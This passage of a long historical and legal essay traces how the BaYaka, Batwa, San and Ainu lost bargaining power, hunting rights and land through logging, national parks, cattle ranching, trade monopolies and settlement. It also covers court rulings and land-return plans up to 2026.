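The village that Kandza and colleagues studied lies on the border between two logging concessions. Until recently people could reach it only by water, but roads now connect it to two logging towns whose workers want meat, so gun owners hire BaYaka hunters more often. For now, logging has made the BaYaka more economically relevant, but it also reduces the game they live on. If hunters can't find game, gun owners have little reason to hire them.

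Conservation rules have left BaYaka with even fewer choices. Congolese law closes large parts of the forest to hunters and forbids night hunting and wire or nylon snares. But officials tolerate night hunting with guns in unprotected forest, so the rules have pushed BaYaka towards the method that requires a Yambe partner. Rangers reportedly enforce the law against BaYaka while colluding in hunts that Bantu villagers organise.

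The economist Jacqueline Doremus compared BaYaka inside and outside logging areas certified for sustainable forestry. Those inside had eaten less meat and starchy food in recent meals and were more likely to have been ill. The areas may have differed in other ways, but limits on hunting are a likely cause.

### Batwa evictions for parks

The Batwa, who lived by hunting and gathering in the mountain forests where the DRC, Uganda and Rwanda meet, lost their homes as well as their hunting rights. In the DRC, the Belgian colonial government made the Kahuzi forest a reserve in 1937, but the Batwa went on living there. In 1970 the Congolese government turned the reserve into the Kahuzi-Biega National Park, to protect gorillas, and banned people from it. In 1975 it enlarged the park from 60,000 to 600,000 hectares. According to the complaint in the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights'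 *Communication 588/15*, about 6,000 families were evicted, and the government neither consulted them nor paid them adequately.

Other communities refused to leave the enlarged park and still live and farm there. The Batwa ended up in makeshift camps on the edge of Bantu villages, with high rates of malnutrition and disease. The park authority wanted a forest without people and had no use for Batwa honey or labour. The villagers might have wanted both, but they did not control the park. The Batwa could still work for their neighbours, but could no longer retreat to the forest when those neighbours treated them badly.

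In 1991 Uganda turned the Bwindi and Mgahinga forests into national parks and excluded the Batwa from them. It also excluded them from the Echuya forest reserve. In Rwanda, Batwa lost their forests to the Volcanoes National Park and to the clearing of the Gishwati forest for pasture and plantations. Since the 1994 genocide, the Rwandan government has discouraged ethnic labels and counted the Batwa among the "historically marginalised", which makes it hard for them to claim land as a people.

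### The rulings and their results

In Uganda, an organisation of Batwa and eleven individuals petitioned the Constitutional Court in 2011. The court ruled ten years later, in *United Organisation for Batwa Development in Uganda v Attorney General* (2021). The justices accepted that the Batwa's ancestors had an interest in the land and held that the government had not paid adequate compensation for it. Justice Elizabeth Musoke acknowledged that officials had paid some money in about 1991, according to Onyango & Company Advocates' *Constitutional Court orders affirmative action in favour of indigenous Batwa people*. New Vision's *Compensate Batwa* quotes her as saying that the eviction had left the Batwa "a landless, destitute people living as squatters" beside the parks.

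The court did not give the Batwa any land. It sent the case to the High Court to choose a remedy, and Musoke urged that court to make sure the Batwa's situation really improved, as Broughton reports in *Legal Nod For Devastated Nomads*. The Attorney General and the Uganda Wildlife Authority then appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Forest Peoples Programme's *Landmark judgement in Uganda highlights conservation's difficult history*. While the appeal was pending, a Wildlife Authority spokesman told Global Press Journal, "We have no compensation plan for them." The Batwa's lawyer expected them to eventually get some money and access to the forest for religion and medicine, which is much less than owning it.

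The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega got a stronger ruling, although their case began less well. A district court dismissed it in 2011 because it considered the matter a constitutional question outside its powers, and an appeal court agreed. The Supreme Court received a further appeal in December 2013 but had not set a hearing date by November 2015, when two organisations took the case to the African Commission, a human rights body of the African Union. The Congolese government never submitted a defence, despite at least eight reminders.

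In a decision adopted in 2022, the Commission found that the forest was the Batwa's customary property and that their presence had not endangered its wildlife. It asked the DRC to let them return, give them title, repeal the laws that kept them out and pay them royalties from business in the forest. It also asked for a development fund, priority for park jobs and a public apology. The Commission did not set an amount for damages because the complainants had not documented their losses. It referred them to the national courts for that, where they had already sought redress once without success.

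Two parts of the decision are open to question. The Commission called the Batwa good stewards of the forest without hearing evidence from the government, and some researchers see little proof that today's Batwa are its custodians, according to Mongabay's *Historic DRC decision on Batwa park evictions faces implementation hurdles* (2024). The Batwa's claim to the land does not depend on their stewardship, since it also rests on their long occupation. The Commission also asked the DRC to remove everyone else from the Batwa's ancestral lands within six months, which would mean evicting people who have farmed there for decades and would probably resist.

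Violence began well before the ruling. Some Batwa went back into the park in 2018, and park guards and soldiers attacked their villages. reddmonitor's *The African Commission recognises* cites a count of at least 20 deaths and 15 victims of group rape, from an investigation by Minority Rights Group, one of the two organisations behind the case. A peace dialogue in Bukavu in 2019 did not end the conflict.

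The decision became public only in July 2024, when ABC News published *African Human Rights Commission condemns Indigenous groups' eviction to protect nature*. That September, in the *Declaration of the Batwa Indigenous People* (2024), Batwa asked the Commission to make sure the government complied, and promised to protect the forest's wildlife. The government had not commented by November. According to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Batwa and park guards were still clashing in June 2026, and rebel groups were using the park as a base for poaching and mining. The Batwa were still displaced from the park in September 2026, so the government had not carried out the Commission's central request.

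The DRC now has a law on the rights of Indigenous peoples, which the Commission had also asked for. It was passed in 2022, two years before the decision became public, so the case may have had little to do with it. In RFI's *RDC* (2026), Benjamin Mulezi wa Banze, a representative of forager communities further south, says little has changed. His people have lost their hunting grounds to another protected area, and the farming and livestock projects meant to compensate them do not exist.

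Armed groups have added to the danger. On 5 March 2026, gunmen believed to belong to the M23 rebel movement killed two Batwa women and three children near Kahuzi-Biega. Forest Peoples Programme's *FPP, MRG, CEDH and ERND denounce the extrajudicial killing of Batwa women* (2026) says the attack was apparently part of a campaign to control Batwa land. Armed groups have also valued the Batwa's skills and labour. In *The first people of the forest still hunted*, Clayton (2026) recalls an earlier visit to a village on the edge of the park, where a soldier ordered a young forager to carry a load of banana leaves over the hills to an army camp. The soldier took the load himself only because a foreign reporter was watching, and muttered that the army would expect more help next time.

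## The San of the Kalahari among herders and ranchers

A BaYaka hunter who dislikes a farmer's terms can go back to the forest. The San of the Kalahari, in Botswana and Namibia, long had a similar refuge in dry country where cattle could not live all year without wells. San is an outsiders' name for several peoples, among them the !Kung. *Hunters, Clients and Squatters* (Biesele, Guenther and colleagues, 1989) puts the number of San in Botswana at nearly 40,000. Most of them lived in farming or herding communities, often working for other people.

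Solway and Lee (1990), in *Foragers, Genuine or Spurious?*, compared two San groups to try to establish when and why the San lost their independence. One group lived in Western Kweneng, in the southern Kalahari, and had been among Bantu-speaking peoples for at least 200 years. The other lived 700 kilometres further north, around Dobe, where herders settled only in the 1920s. Solway and Lee counted a group as autonomous if it could survive without its trading partners, so they did not treat evidence of trade alone as proof of dependency.

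### Western Kweneng: furs, wells and ploughs

In the early nineteenth century, the San of Western Kweneng shared their land with the Kgalagadi, who also lived mainly by hunting and gathering. More Kgalagadi arrived after 1820 as refugees from war, bringing goats, sheep and dogs. By the Kgalagadi's own account, the San taught them how to live in the desert. The San in turn hunted with Kgalagadi dogs.

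From about 1840 the Kwena, a Tswana chiefdom on the eastern edge of the desert, wanted guns to defend themselves against the Boers. To buy them they needed furs, ivory and ostrich feathers, which they took from the Kgalagadi as tribute. The San did some of the hunting. They brought the skins and often part of the meat to the Kgalagadi who owned the dogs and guns, and got tobacco for the skins and their labour. The missionary David Livingstone saw between 20,000 and 30,000 skins made into cloaks while he lived with the Kwena.

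A colonial officer who passed through in 1887 called the San the Kgalagadi's "slaves pure and simple", but he also reported that the San had no fixed home and moved to wherever melons and roots were plentiful. Solway and Lee doubt that people who could move around like this were slaves, and think the Kgalagadi lacked the power to hold anyone for long. The evidence is thin, because few travellers visited the area and much of its history comes from what residents told Solway in the 1970s and 1980s. But leaving could be dangerous. In a comment printed with Solway and Lee's article, the anthropologist Robert Hitchcock cited government reports from the 1930s of masters elsewhere in the country who beat San for leaving, and of some San who were killed.

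Towards the end of the nineteenth century the Kwena's hold weakened, and the Kgalagadi began to keep cattle, which they at first had poorer relatives look after. By the 1940s they were also buying ploughs and digging better wells with money from trade and from work in South Africa's mines. A well was the private property of the people who dug it. The Kgalagadi came to control many of the better-watered pans, shallow basins where the San had probably spent the dry season. The San could still gather food in the surrounding country, but they had to reach an agreement with a well's owner to drink from it.

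Ploughing and larger herds meant more work, just when young Kgalagadi men were leaving for the mines. The San took on the work, and by the 1950s they were the Kgalagadi's casual labour force. The Kgalagadi liked to say that they were helping the San, but many admitted when pressed, "We are lucky, we have Bushmen." Meanwhile, the Kgalagadi's fields and cattle were ruining the land for foraging. Clearing and ploughing exposed the soil to erosion, and game and wild plants became scarcer around the villages.

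So the San lost standing even as their work became more valuable to the Kgalagadi than ever. Their alternative to this work had shrunk to living on whatever they could find within reach of water. They kept some choice about when to work and for whom, and some still left for the bush in the wet season. "We only come back because of thirst," one woman explained.

### Dobe: herding other people's cattle

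A waterless belt 70 to 200 kilometres wide surrounds Dobe and kept herders from settling there until much later. The local !Kung traded furs, honey and ivory to farmers near the Okavango swamps for iron and tobacco. In the 1870s European hunters came for elephants. One party killed 400 in 1877, and the !Kung remembered those years fondly because there was so much meat. From the 1880s Tswana came in ox-wagons to hunt, trade and graze their cattle, and went home at the end of each season.

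Some !Kung then began to look after Tswana cattle under an arrangement called *mafisa*, or cattle-lending. The owner left part of his herd with a !Kung family, who drank the milk and could eat any animal that died naturally or that a predator killed. He came back occasionally to count the cattle and could take them away if he was dissatisfied. The family could also give notice. Solway and Lee describe a calf as an optional reward for good work, whereas Biesele and colleagues say the owner paid the family one female calf a year, from which a lucky family could build a small herd.

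Mafisa could make a family dependent, since the cattle's owner could withdraw its food supply whenever he liked. Among the Dobe !Kung, though, only a minority kept borrowed cattle, and a family that lost its herd or tired of it could join relatives who still hunted and gathered nearby. The families also had more independence because the owners lived far away. They kept the cattle on their own land and decided for themselves what to do each day, while San herders in Western Kweneng worked in the village, where their employers could watch them.

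The !Kung also had some say over who used their land. Herders who wanted to bring cattle to a waterhole had to convince the families who held it that they would hire local !Kung and be generous with milk and meat. Biesele and colleagues regard the milk as a kind of compensation for the grazing, though far less than the land was worth.

Few San elsewhere got such terms. In the eastern Kalahari, Hitchcock found that fewer than 1 per cent of 666 households had mafisa animals. Cattle owners often told him that the San were a bad risk.

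Herero herders began to settle around Dobe in the mid-1920s, twenty years after German colonists had driven their people out of Namibia. Many more came after 1954. By 1963 the area had about 460 !Kung, 340 Herero and other outsiders, and 2,000 cattle. The Herero lived beside their herds and hired young !Kung men individually. A trading store opened in 1967 and later offered some of these men wages. Biesele and colleagues describe the terms of each kind of work.

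| Employer | Arrangement | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tswana owners | A family kept the herd near its own camp, and the owner visited three or four times a year | Milk, meat from animals that died, and a calf |
| Herero owners | A young man and his family lived at the owner's cattle post for a year | Food, clothing, a donkey and, at the end of the year, a female calf |
| Trading store | Young men looked after cattle and drove them about 350 kilometres to market | 13 to 20 rand a month and rations |

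About half of the young !Kung men were working with cattle at any one time in 1963, but most eventually went back to their camps to marry. Solway and Lee's best evidence that they could give up this work comes from a drought the following year. The Herero's crops failed and their cows gave no milk, yet the !Kung got by without visible hardship, and Herero women went out gathering alongside them. This evidence comes from only one drought, and the argument applies only to the !Kung who lived in their own camps, about 70 per cent of them. The rest lived at the cattle posts as retainers.

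It is less clear how much the Herero needed the !Kung. Solway and Lee thought the Herero could not have prospered as they did in the 1960s and 1970s without !Kung labour. Henry Harpending and Patricia Draper, who had also worked in the area, disagreed, because cattle there found their own pasture and walked home in the evening, and few Herero men had left to work elsewhere. When the !Kung moved into villages of their own in the 1980s, the Herero seemed relieved, because they felt their !Kung dependants had eaten more than they produced. If Harpending and Draper were right, the !Kung owed their freedom in the 1960s to being able to live off the bush, and hardly at all to their value as workers.

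### How Dobe stopped being a refuge

The herders destroyed this freedom without driving anyone off the land. By 1970 their cattle had stripped the grass from many square kilometres and trampled the places where edible roots grew, and their goats had destroyed thousands of berry bushes. Harvests of mongongo nuts, a staple food at Dobe, fell noticeably in the 1980s. Just across the border in Namibia, a dozen newly drilled deep wells lowered the water table.

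Hunting would still have been possible, but Botswana's game department enforced stricter rules, and many men stopped hunting for fear of arrest. The government relaxed the rules in 1987, after an aerial survey found plenty of game. Between 1980 and 1987 it also handed out food on a large scale. By then the !Kung depended more on the state than on their Herero neighbours.

Some !Kung tried to become herders. When a family acquired animals, its relatives expected it to share them, as people in a !Kung camp share food. Biesele and colleagues explain that a family that shared its animals soon had too few to live on, while one that refused became known as stingy. Many Tswana also refused to sell cattle to San, and employers who paid in cattle often gave only males, so the worker's herd could not grow.

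In 1975 Botswana adopted a grazing policy that made owning cattle even more important. The government planned to divide some communal land into ranches of about 6,400 hectares and lease them to people who had livestock and a water source there. Hunting and gathering on the land gave the San no claim to it. Isak Utuhile, the Tswana headman at Dobe, advised the !Kung to dig wells, because officials would recognise a well as a basis for a claim. The !Kung started several by hand, but finishing and registering them took painfully long.

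A little earlier, two groups of !Kung at Kauri, 160 kilometres to the east, had done better with crops. They worked for cattle owners and had cleared fields of their own, and in 1972 the local land board granted them rights to those fields. Drought and then flood ruined the next harvests, but the fields kept providing part of their food for years.

### Were the San already an underclass?

Wilmsen (1986) argued in *Foragers for Life* that the San had lost their independence many centuries earlier, when herding peoples drew them into a regional economy. In his view, the foragers whom anthropologists met in the 1950s and 1960s were poor people no longer needed in that economy.

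According to Wilmsen, the San were important producers in the nineteenth century. They mined copper, controlled a valuable trade in salt, and killed hundreds of elephants a year for ivory. Some owned cattle. But Tswana chiefs got guns and horses through the same trade and used them to tighten their control over the San. The chiefs took the San's cattle and reduced many San to servants.

Then the market for the San's skills collapsed. In the 1880s the elephants ran out and ostrich feathers went out of fashion in Europe. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, broke out in 1896 and killed about three-quarters of southern Africa's cattle. Herding grew afterwards but did not create enough jobs because, as Wilmsen noted, it takes fewer people to look after a hundred cattle than to hunt one elephant. San who could not find work at a cattle post had to live on wild food and whatever tobacco, cloth and tools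 their employed relatives could spare. Herders could call on them when they needed extra hands, and did not have to feed them the rest of the time. On this account, the San took up full-time foraging because their work was no longer much needed.

The evidence for early trade is good. Farmers and herders were living in the Tsodilo Hills, about 125 kilometres from Dobe, by the sixth century AD. At Nqoma, a village there that dates from about AD 850 to 1090, the archaeologist James Denbow and his colleagues found glass beads and sea shells from the Indian Ocean trade, along with many stone tools and the bones of wild game. Denbow concluded that local foragers had become part of the village's economy. At Dobe, however, archaeologists have found only a few pieces of pottery and iron from before the twentieth century, which the !Kung could have got through occasional barter. Denbow objected that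 nobody who could recognise such villages had spent more than a few hours looking for them there.

Draper recorded the life stories of 13 elderly !Kung in 1988, and 12 of them said they had spent their early childhood in the bush without any contact with Bantu-speaking people. This fits Solway and Lee's account of Dobe. But even the oldest, who were in their nineties, were too young to remember the time before the ivory trade collapsed. Their parents might have been the discarded hunters Wilmsen describes.

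The two sides disagree even on the number of cattle. Wilmsen used veterinary records that show about 10,000 in the valleys around Dobe in the 1950s and early 1960s. That is five times Solway and Lee's figure for 1963, though the two sides' population figures are similar. They may have drawn the boundaries differently. If the larger number is right, the cattle were probably damaging the wild plants sooner than Solway and Lee thought, and the bush was already a poorer refuge in 1963.

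Wilmsen also pointed out that Tswana and Herero owned 99 per cent of the cattle around Dobe. This is strong evidence of inequality, but it does not show that the !Kung needed the owners to survive. The 1964 drought is more direct evidence on that question, and it supports Solway and Lee. Wilmsen's account is more convincing for eastern Botswana, where Tswana chiefs were strong enough to seize cattle and claim servants. The people of Dobe were only about 1 per cent of Botswana's San and lived in one of the country's most remote places, so their independence is weak evidence of how most San lived.

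### The Ghanzi ranches

It is much easier to tell when employers stopped needing the San at Ghanzi, in western Botswana. About 50 Afrikaner families settled there between 1895 and 1899, after Britain declared the area Crown land without negotiating with the San who lived on it. *Social Change Among Bushmen of the Eastern Ghanzi Ridge* (Silberbauer, 1974) described these settlers as poor and isolated. The San were the only workers they could get.

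San herded the settlers' cattle, worked in their fields and kept house for them. They received rations, drew water from the ranchers' wells, and continued to hunt and gather on the unfenced land. Their lives changed so little that for many years they did not realise they had lost the land.

Silberbauer thought relations between the two groups were unusually friendly, but the settlers' own letters suggest this did not last. In 1920 the settlers complained to the colonial government about "useless wild Bushmen, who will not work" and asked it to give the unfarmed land to ex-soldiers (Ramsay 2018, *Ghanzi In History (Part 7)*). They also wanted other Africans removed from the district and the San to stay as landless farm workers.

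Some San fought back. In 1922 a man named Samkoa led a revolt just across the border in Namibia, where his band had been living on a German family's farm. He had as many as 300 followers, and the magistrate of Gobabis died in one of their clashes with the police. San farm workers in both countries regarded Samkoa as a hero.

The ranchers' need for San labour fell sharply after the colonial government enlarged the ranching area in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It sold about 150 ranches as freehold, so owners could now borrow against their land to pay for improvements. Fences kept the cattle in, so ranchers needed fewer herders. Engine pumps replaced the hand-cranked windlasses at the wells. Ranchers also bought more valuable breeds and brought in Bantu-speaking workers to handle them, and cash wages drew more of these workers to the area. Many of the new ranchers preferred Black workers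 to San in any case.

Silberbauer estimated that unemployment among the San on the ranches had risen to about 75 per cent by 1964. They could not go back to foraging, because larger herds had eaten the wild plants, and fences and hunters with powerful rifles had wiped out most of the antelope. The ranches were producing more beef than ever, and the San had become squatters on land where their grandparents had hunted. Aboriginal workers on Australian cattle stations faced similar changes at about that time.

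Ranchers began to evict the San. Communities of 40 to 80 people broke up into groups of a few households, which drifted from ranch to ranch. Between 1966 and 1968, more than 90 per cent of the cases in the Ghanzi court were for cattle theft. The anthropologist Mathias Guenther, who co-wrote the 1989 survey, found that ranchers who let San families stay lost few or no cattle, while evictions often set off a wave of thefts. Theft gave ranchers some reason to tolerate people whose work they no longer needed. But San convicts served six to twelve months of hard labour, and the ranchers asked the government for more police and for a distant settlement to which it could move the squatters.

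A survey in the 1970s found that 77 per cent of the San on the ranches were intensely dissatisfied with their lives. When Guenther returned in 1974, after five years away, he found them angrier and better informed about their rights. In 1973, a San worker had reported a white rancher to the police for mistreating him, and the rancher had gone to jail.

### Removal from the Central Kalahari Game Reserve

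The Central Kalahari Game Reserve, east of the ranches, was one of the last places where San could still live largely by foraging. The law kept large villages and cattle herds out of it. Many San in Western Kweneng had roots there and saw it as a refuge. Biesele and colleagues report about 2,900 San in the reserve in 1969.

In the 1990s and early 2000s the government moved these communities out. It argued that wildlife needed protection and that services were hard to provide in such a remote place, according to Mongabay's *Botswana honors 97-year-old who fought eviction of Indigenous people in Kalahari* (2026). Roy Sesana, the man in the headline, and other San challenged the removals in the High Court.

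They won in December 2006. The court held that the San had lawfully occupied the land and that the government had removed them without their consent, but it did not require the government to restore the water and other services it had cut off. Officials applied the ruling narrowly, letting the surviving applicants named in the case return freely but requiring permits from other San, including some of the applicants' relatives. Those who went back had hardly any water and had to sue again. In 2011 the Court of Appeal allowed them to use a borehole at their own expense.

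The restrictions even applied to burials. When Pitseng Gaoberekwe's family wanted to bury him in the reserve, the state objected, and his body lay in a mortuary for three years. The family buried him in the reserve in December 2025. *Gov’t concedes Gaoberekwe burial ruling sets precedent, framing it as restorative justice* (Rasaka, 2026) reported that the government has since accepted that the decision to allow the burial sets a precedent.

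### The plan to return the land

By the time of the burial, Botswana had a new president, Duma Boko, a lawyer who had once represented San from the reserve. On 9 November 2026 he announced that the government planned to return 52,000 square kilometres of ancestral land in the reserve to Indigenous communities. A government committee that began work in February 2025 had recommended the return.

The return is still a plan. The state-run Daily News calls it a "proposed restitution", and its report of Boko's speech mentions no date. It is also unclear whether the communities would own the land or only have the right to live and hunt on it. For now they have to rely on the court rulings of 2006 and 2011 and on the precedent of the burial.

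San campaigners have welcomed the plan, though some want guarantees. Khoebee Satau, who chairs the regional branch of an African Indigenous organisation, told a Botswanan newspaper that the communities would need basic services and protection from mining and tourism companies (allAfrica's *Botswana*, 2026). Joseph Mbaiwa, a professor at the Okavango Research Institute and the plan's most prominent critic, says in the same article that he fears it would harm conservation and tourism. He also expects other communities to demand the return of land in Moremi Game Reserve and Chobe National Park.

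Mbaiwa is probably right about the other claims. Kebareeditse Ntshogotho, a San resident of Khwai, said that people there would ask to go back to Moremi, from which the government had allegedly removed them at gunpoint. But a community's claim is no weaker because others lost their land in the same way. Mbaiwa has a better point when he asks how many San want to return to the Central Kalahari, since some now have ranches and livestock outside the reserve. The answer would help determine how much water and how many clinics the returning communities would need, and how much they would affect the wildlife.

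*Indigenous leaders press Botswana on recognition and land rights* (Rasaka, 2026) describes a declaration that Indigenous leaders from across Botswana presented to the government later in November. The leaders want communal title to their land, two reserved seats in Parliament, and an end to the official use of "Basarwa", the Tswana word for the San. They also want the law to recognise hunting and gathering as a legitimate use of land. The law did not do so in 1975, so the !Kung at Dobe had to dig wells to prove that they were using their land.

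Boko has promised to consult the communities but has asked them to be patient. On 25 November he told a delegation from the Khoena, another Indigenous community, that the government would consider their concerns one by one. According to a second report in allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026), he suggested that some of their grievances could go to a Constitutional Court, which Botswana has not yet set up.

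## The Ainu under Japanese trade and settlement

The Ainu, the Indigenous people of Hokkaido, southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands, started out with far more bargaining power than the San. Salmon filled their rivers every autumn, and the Ainu dried enough to last the winter. They also hunted deer and bear, gathered lily bulbs and grew some millet. Each village had a headman, and the villages along a river defended its fishing and hunting grounds together. People in Japan wanted Ainu goods, and the Japanese domain that came to control the trade had hardly any other income. Even so, the Ainu lost control of the prices of their goods, then of their labour and finally of their land.

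### From many buyers to one

According to the Hokkaido Museum, Ainu traders travelled freely to Honshu, Japan's main island, until the early seventeenth century. They sold bear and sea otter pelts, eagle feathers and dried fish, and took home rice, sake, tobacco, ironware and lacquerware. Samurai who hunted with hawks also prized birds from the north. Other Ainu traded through Sakhalin with the peoples of the Amur River, who supplied Chinese silk. An Ainu trader who disliked the price in one port could try another.

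The lords of a small Japanese settlement on Hokkaido's southern tip ended this. In 1593 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who then ruled Japan, recognised their monopoly on trade with the Ainu, according to the history wiki Samurai Archives. The family later took the name Matsumae, and the Tokugawa shoguns confirmed its monopoly. Other domains paid their samurai in rice, but rice would not grow so far north. The Matsumae domain instead gave senior vassals the right to trade with the Ainu on a particular stretch of coast. From about 1630 these vassals went to the Ainu settlements to trade, and the Ainu could no longer sell their goods in Honshu.

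In some trading areas, prices then became much worse for the Ainu. According to Tabi Samurai Japan's *Battle of Shakushain*, an account on a travel website, 100 dried salmon once bought 2 *to* of rice, or about 36 litres. Under the new system they bought only 0.7 or 0.8 *to*, a cut of 60 to 65 per cent. Two prices are weak evidence, and rice may also have become more expensive in Honshu. But the bargaining formula predicts that sellers will get less when they lose their other buyers. The salmon were as useful as before, but a family that refused the domain's price now had to do without rice and, more seriously, iron.

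The domain was in a weak position too, since it could not survive without Ainu goods. But it bought as a single body, while the Ainu sold village by village. *Ainu Ethnogenesis and State Evasion (12th-17th Centuries)* calls it doubtful that the various Ainu groups even thought of themselves as one people. The domain could do without any one village's goods, so no village could get a better price by holding out alone.

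The Matsumae domain also used trade to display its power. The University of Oregon's *The Uimam* describes the formal audiences at which Ainu traders exchanged goods with the domain. The traders had to sit on the ground and bow to officials seated above them, then dance, wrestle and shoot arrows for their hosts.

### Shakushain's war

The largest Ainu revolt, in 1669, grew out of a feud between two groups in eastern Hokkaido over hunting and fishing grounds. An envoy from one group died on his way home from asking the Matsumae for help, and a rumour spread that the Japanese had poisoned him. Shakushain, the leader of the other group, called on Ainu across the island to attack the Japanese. They killed about 270 Japanese who had come to Ainu villages, according to *Shakushain's Revolt of 1669* (Kiyama 1979), and the alarmed Matsumae domain asked for armies from Honshu.

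Not all the Ainu joined in. Haukase, a chief on the Ishikari River, reportedly told the Matsumae that his people had no need of their ships, because they had always lived on fish and deer. He was describing a good alternative to trade, but many other Ainu had come to rely on imported goods. The domain could punish them by withholding trade, and it also had muskets. Its commanders invited Shakushain to make peace and killed him at the meeting. Ainu leaders then had to swear loyalty to the domain and promise not to take their furs and dried salmon to anyone else.

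### The contract fisheries

The vassals gradually transferred their trading rights to merchants in return for fees, and most had done so by the first half of the eighteenth century, according to Tabi Samurai Japan. Historians call this the contract-fishery system. A merchant paid a fixed fee and kept whatever he earned beyond it, so he had reason to get as much as he could out of his stretch of coast before the lease ran out.

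At first the merchants bought fish from the Ainu. Later they set up their own large fisheries, many of them for herring, which they processed into fertiliser for farms in Honshu, and so they needed workers more than suppliers. *Making "Useful Citizens" of Ainu Subjects in Early Twentieth-Century Japan* (Howell, 2004) traces the spread of wage labour among the Ainu from southern and western Hokkaido in the late eighteenth century to the Kurils and southern Sakhalin by the early nineteenth. Merchants exploited the Ainu's need for iron and other goods to tie them to this work. The same merchant could be a family's employer, its only customer and its only source of tools, so he could reduce what its work could buy by cutting wages or raising the price of tools.

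In 1789 Ainu in eastern Hokkaido and on nearby Kunashir revolted against a merchant's fisheries, complaining of miserable pay and violent overseers. They killed 71 Japanese, and the domain executed 37 Ainu. The revolt never spread across the island as Shakushain's war had.

The fisheries also broke up families. Matsuura Takeshirō, who explored Hokkaido in the 1840s and 1850s, reported that overseers took able-bodied men and women to distant stations, leaving old people and children to feed themselves. Some overseers kept the wives of absent workers as concubines. Smallpox, measles and syphilis spread through contact with Japanese workers and traders. Ainu had traditionally fled to the mountains when smallpox broke out, but people working at a fishery found it harder to leave. Japanese counts suggest that the Ainu population fell by a quarter to a third in the first half of the nineteenth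 century.

The Ainu were needed as workers, which gave them some protection, though of an unwelcome kind. The domain had no plan to replace them, and because its privileges rested on its monopoly of trade with a foreign people, it wanted them to remain foreign. It discouraged them from speaking Japanese or dressing like Japanese, and it kept most Japanese settlers out of their territory.

### Walker and Howell on when the Ainu lost their independence

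Historians disagree about how much the Ainu had already lost by 1868, when a new imperial government replaced the shoguns. Brett Walker's *The Conquest of Ainu Lands* emphasises trade and ecology. According to its publisher, the University of California Press, the book argues that two centuries of contact had changed the Ainu's environment, diseases, ceremonies and material life by the early nineteenth century. For example, hunters killed deer for the skin trade as well as for food, leaving fewer of the deer they would have needed to live without Japanese goods.

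Howell gives more weight to labour and dates the collapse of traditional Ainu society later, to the early twentieth century, attributing it to mass immigration and rapid development. He agrees that the Ainu economy of hunting, fishing and gathering was beyond repair by 1868, but argues that the changes had come slowly enough for the Ainu to adapt while keeping their society and culture largely intact.

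The two accounts are compatible if the Ainu lost their outside option and their communities at different times. Walker's evidence is strongest on the first loss. By 1800 few Ainu could have returned to the life that Haukase described. Howell's later date fits the evidence on language and housing, which changed fastest after 1890. Ainu communities may have outlasted the outside option because merchants wanted Ainu workers and had little use for the land behind the beaches.

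### Hokkaido becomes farmland

The new government did want that land. In 1869 it renamed the island Hokkaido and set out to settle it with farmers from the south, partly to keep Russia from taking it. Howell writes that the authorities largely ignored the Ainu for about fifteen years. Settlers brought their own labour, as in Wolfe's account of colonies founded to acquire land. Soon after 1900 Hokkaido had a million people, fewer than 2 per cent of them officially Ainu.

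The government treated the land as its own to distribute. In the 1870s it began restricting deer hunting and salmon fishing, and by the later part of the Meiji era (1868–1912) it had banned salmon fishing in rivers throughout Hokkaido. Overhunting also made deer scarce. Howell cites the Ainu writer Shigeru Kayano's account of an elderly man whom police arrested for poaching salmon in the river near his home.

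Officials also moved whole communities to make way for development. The historian Masahito Ogawa counted twenty major forced relocations before 1899. In the mid-1880s, officials in two of Hokkaido's three prefectures tried to turn the Ainu into farmers. They took people out of fairly secure jobs as fishers, lumberjacks and construction workers and had them grow onions, radishes and potatoes on a small scale. Employers still had a use for these workers, but officials believed that proper Japanese subjects farmed.

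### The Protection Act of 1899

The government made this belief the basis of its Ainu policy in the Hokkaido Former Aborigine Protection Act of 1899. Like the allotment of Native American land in the United States, the law gave plots to individual households, in this case up to 5 *chō* (about 5 hectares) each. Owners paid no land tax for thirty years, but they could not sell or mortgage their plots, and the state would take back any land they had not cultivated within fifteen years.

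Howell estimates that even the full 5 *chō* was barely half of what a typical household needed in Hokkaido's climate, and few households got the full amount. By about 1909 the state had run out of land to give, having distributed 9,656 *chō* to 3,850 of the 4,314 known Ainu households. The average was 2.5 *chō* each, roughly a quarter of what a family needed, and some plots were unsurveyed wasteland. Meanwhile, under an 1897 law, a settler could apply for up to 500 *chō* to clear for crops. Howell points out that giving the Ainu enough fertile land would have left less for the immigrants the government wanted.

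Most of the granted land soon passed out of Ainu ownership. The state took back 21.5 per cent of it because nobody had cultivated it. The law forbade sales, but a loophole allowed leases, and many owners let their plots to Japanese tenants. This was often a sensible choice, since farming generally paid less than wage labour. But after the Second World War, a national land reform that turned tenants into owners transferred another 25.6 per cent to Japanese tenants. By 1987 only about 15 per cent of the granted land still belonged to Ainu. Sales, which the government began to permit in 1937, probably account for much of the rest.

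The Ainu had title to these plots, and the ban on sales protected them from buyers and creditors, but not from the state, which had made the rules. Under the law, the government also promised help with tools, medical care and school fees, but it funded this from property the Ainu already held in common, which Hokkaido's governor managed. In 1935, the government invited officials, scholars and prominent Ainu to discuss changes. They agreed that most Ainu made their living outside farming, and suggested loans for fishing gear and for workshops making carvings to sell to tourists.

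### Schools, incomes and who counts as Ainu

School enrolment among Ainu children rose from under 45 per cent in 1901 to more than 99 per cent in 1927. For part of this period, Ainu pupils attended separate schools and received four years of schooling, while Japanese pupils received six. Tokusaburō Takekuma, a teacher who in 1918 became the first Ainu to publish a book, wanted the same schooling for both. He hoped education would make the Ainu "useful citizens", and he thought their background should never be an excuse for failure.

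The schools did not allow children to speak Ainu. In a 1993 government survey, only 5 of 642 respondents said they could hold a conversation in the language. Many Ainu still thought of themselves as Ainu, although officials had long expected the identity to disappear with the customs.

Nobody knows how many Ainu there were. In 1871 the state stopped recording them separately in its population registers, and later estimates covered only people in known Ainu communities. These estimates stayed around 17,000 until the Second World War, but they left out anyone who had moved to a city, even if their neighbours still treated them as Ainu. When officials tried to define an Ainu person in 1900, they settled on someone whom "anyone would recognize as an aborigine".

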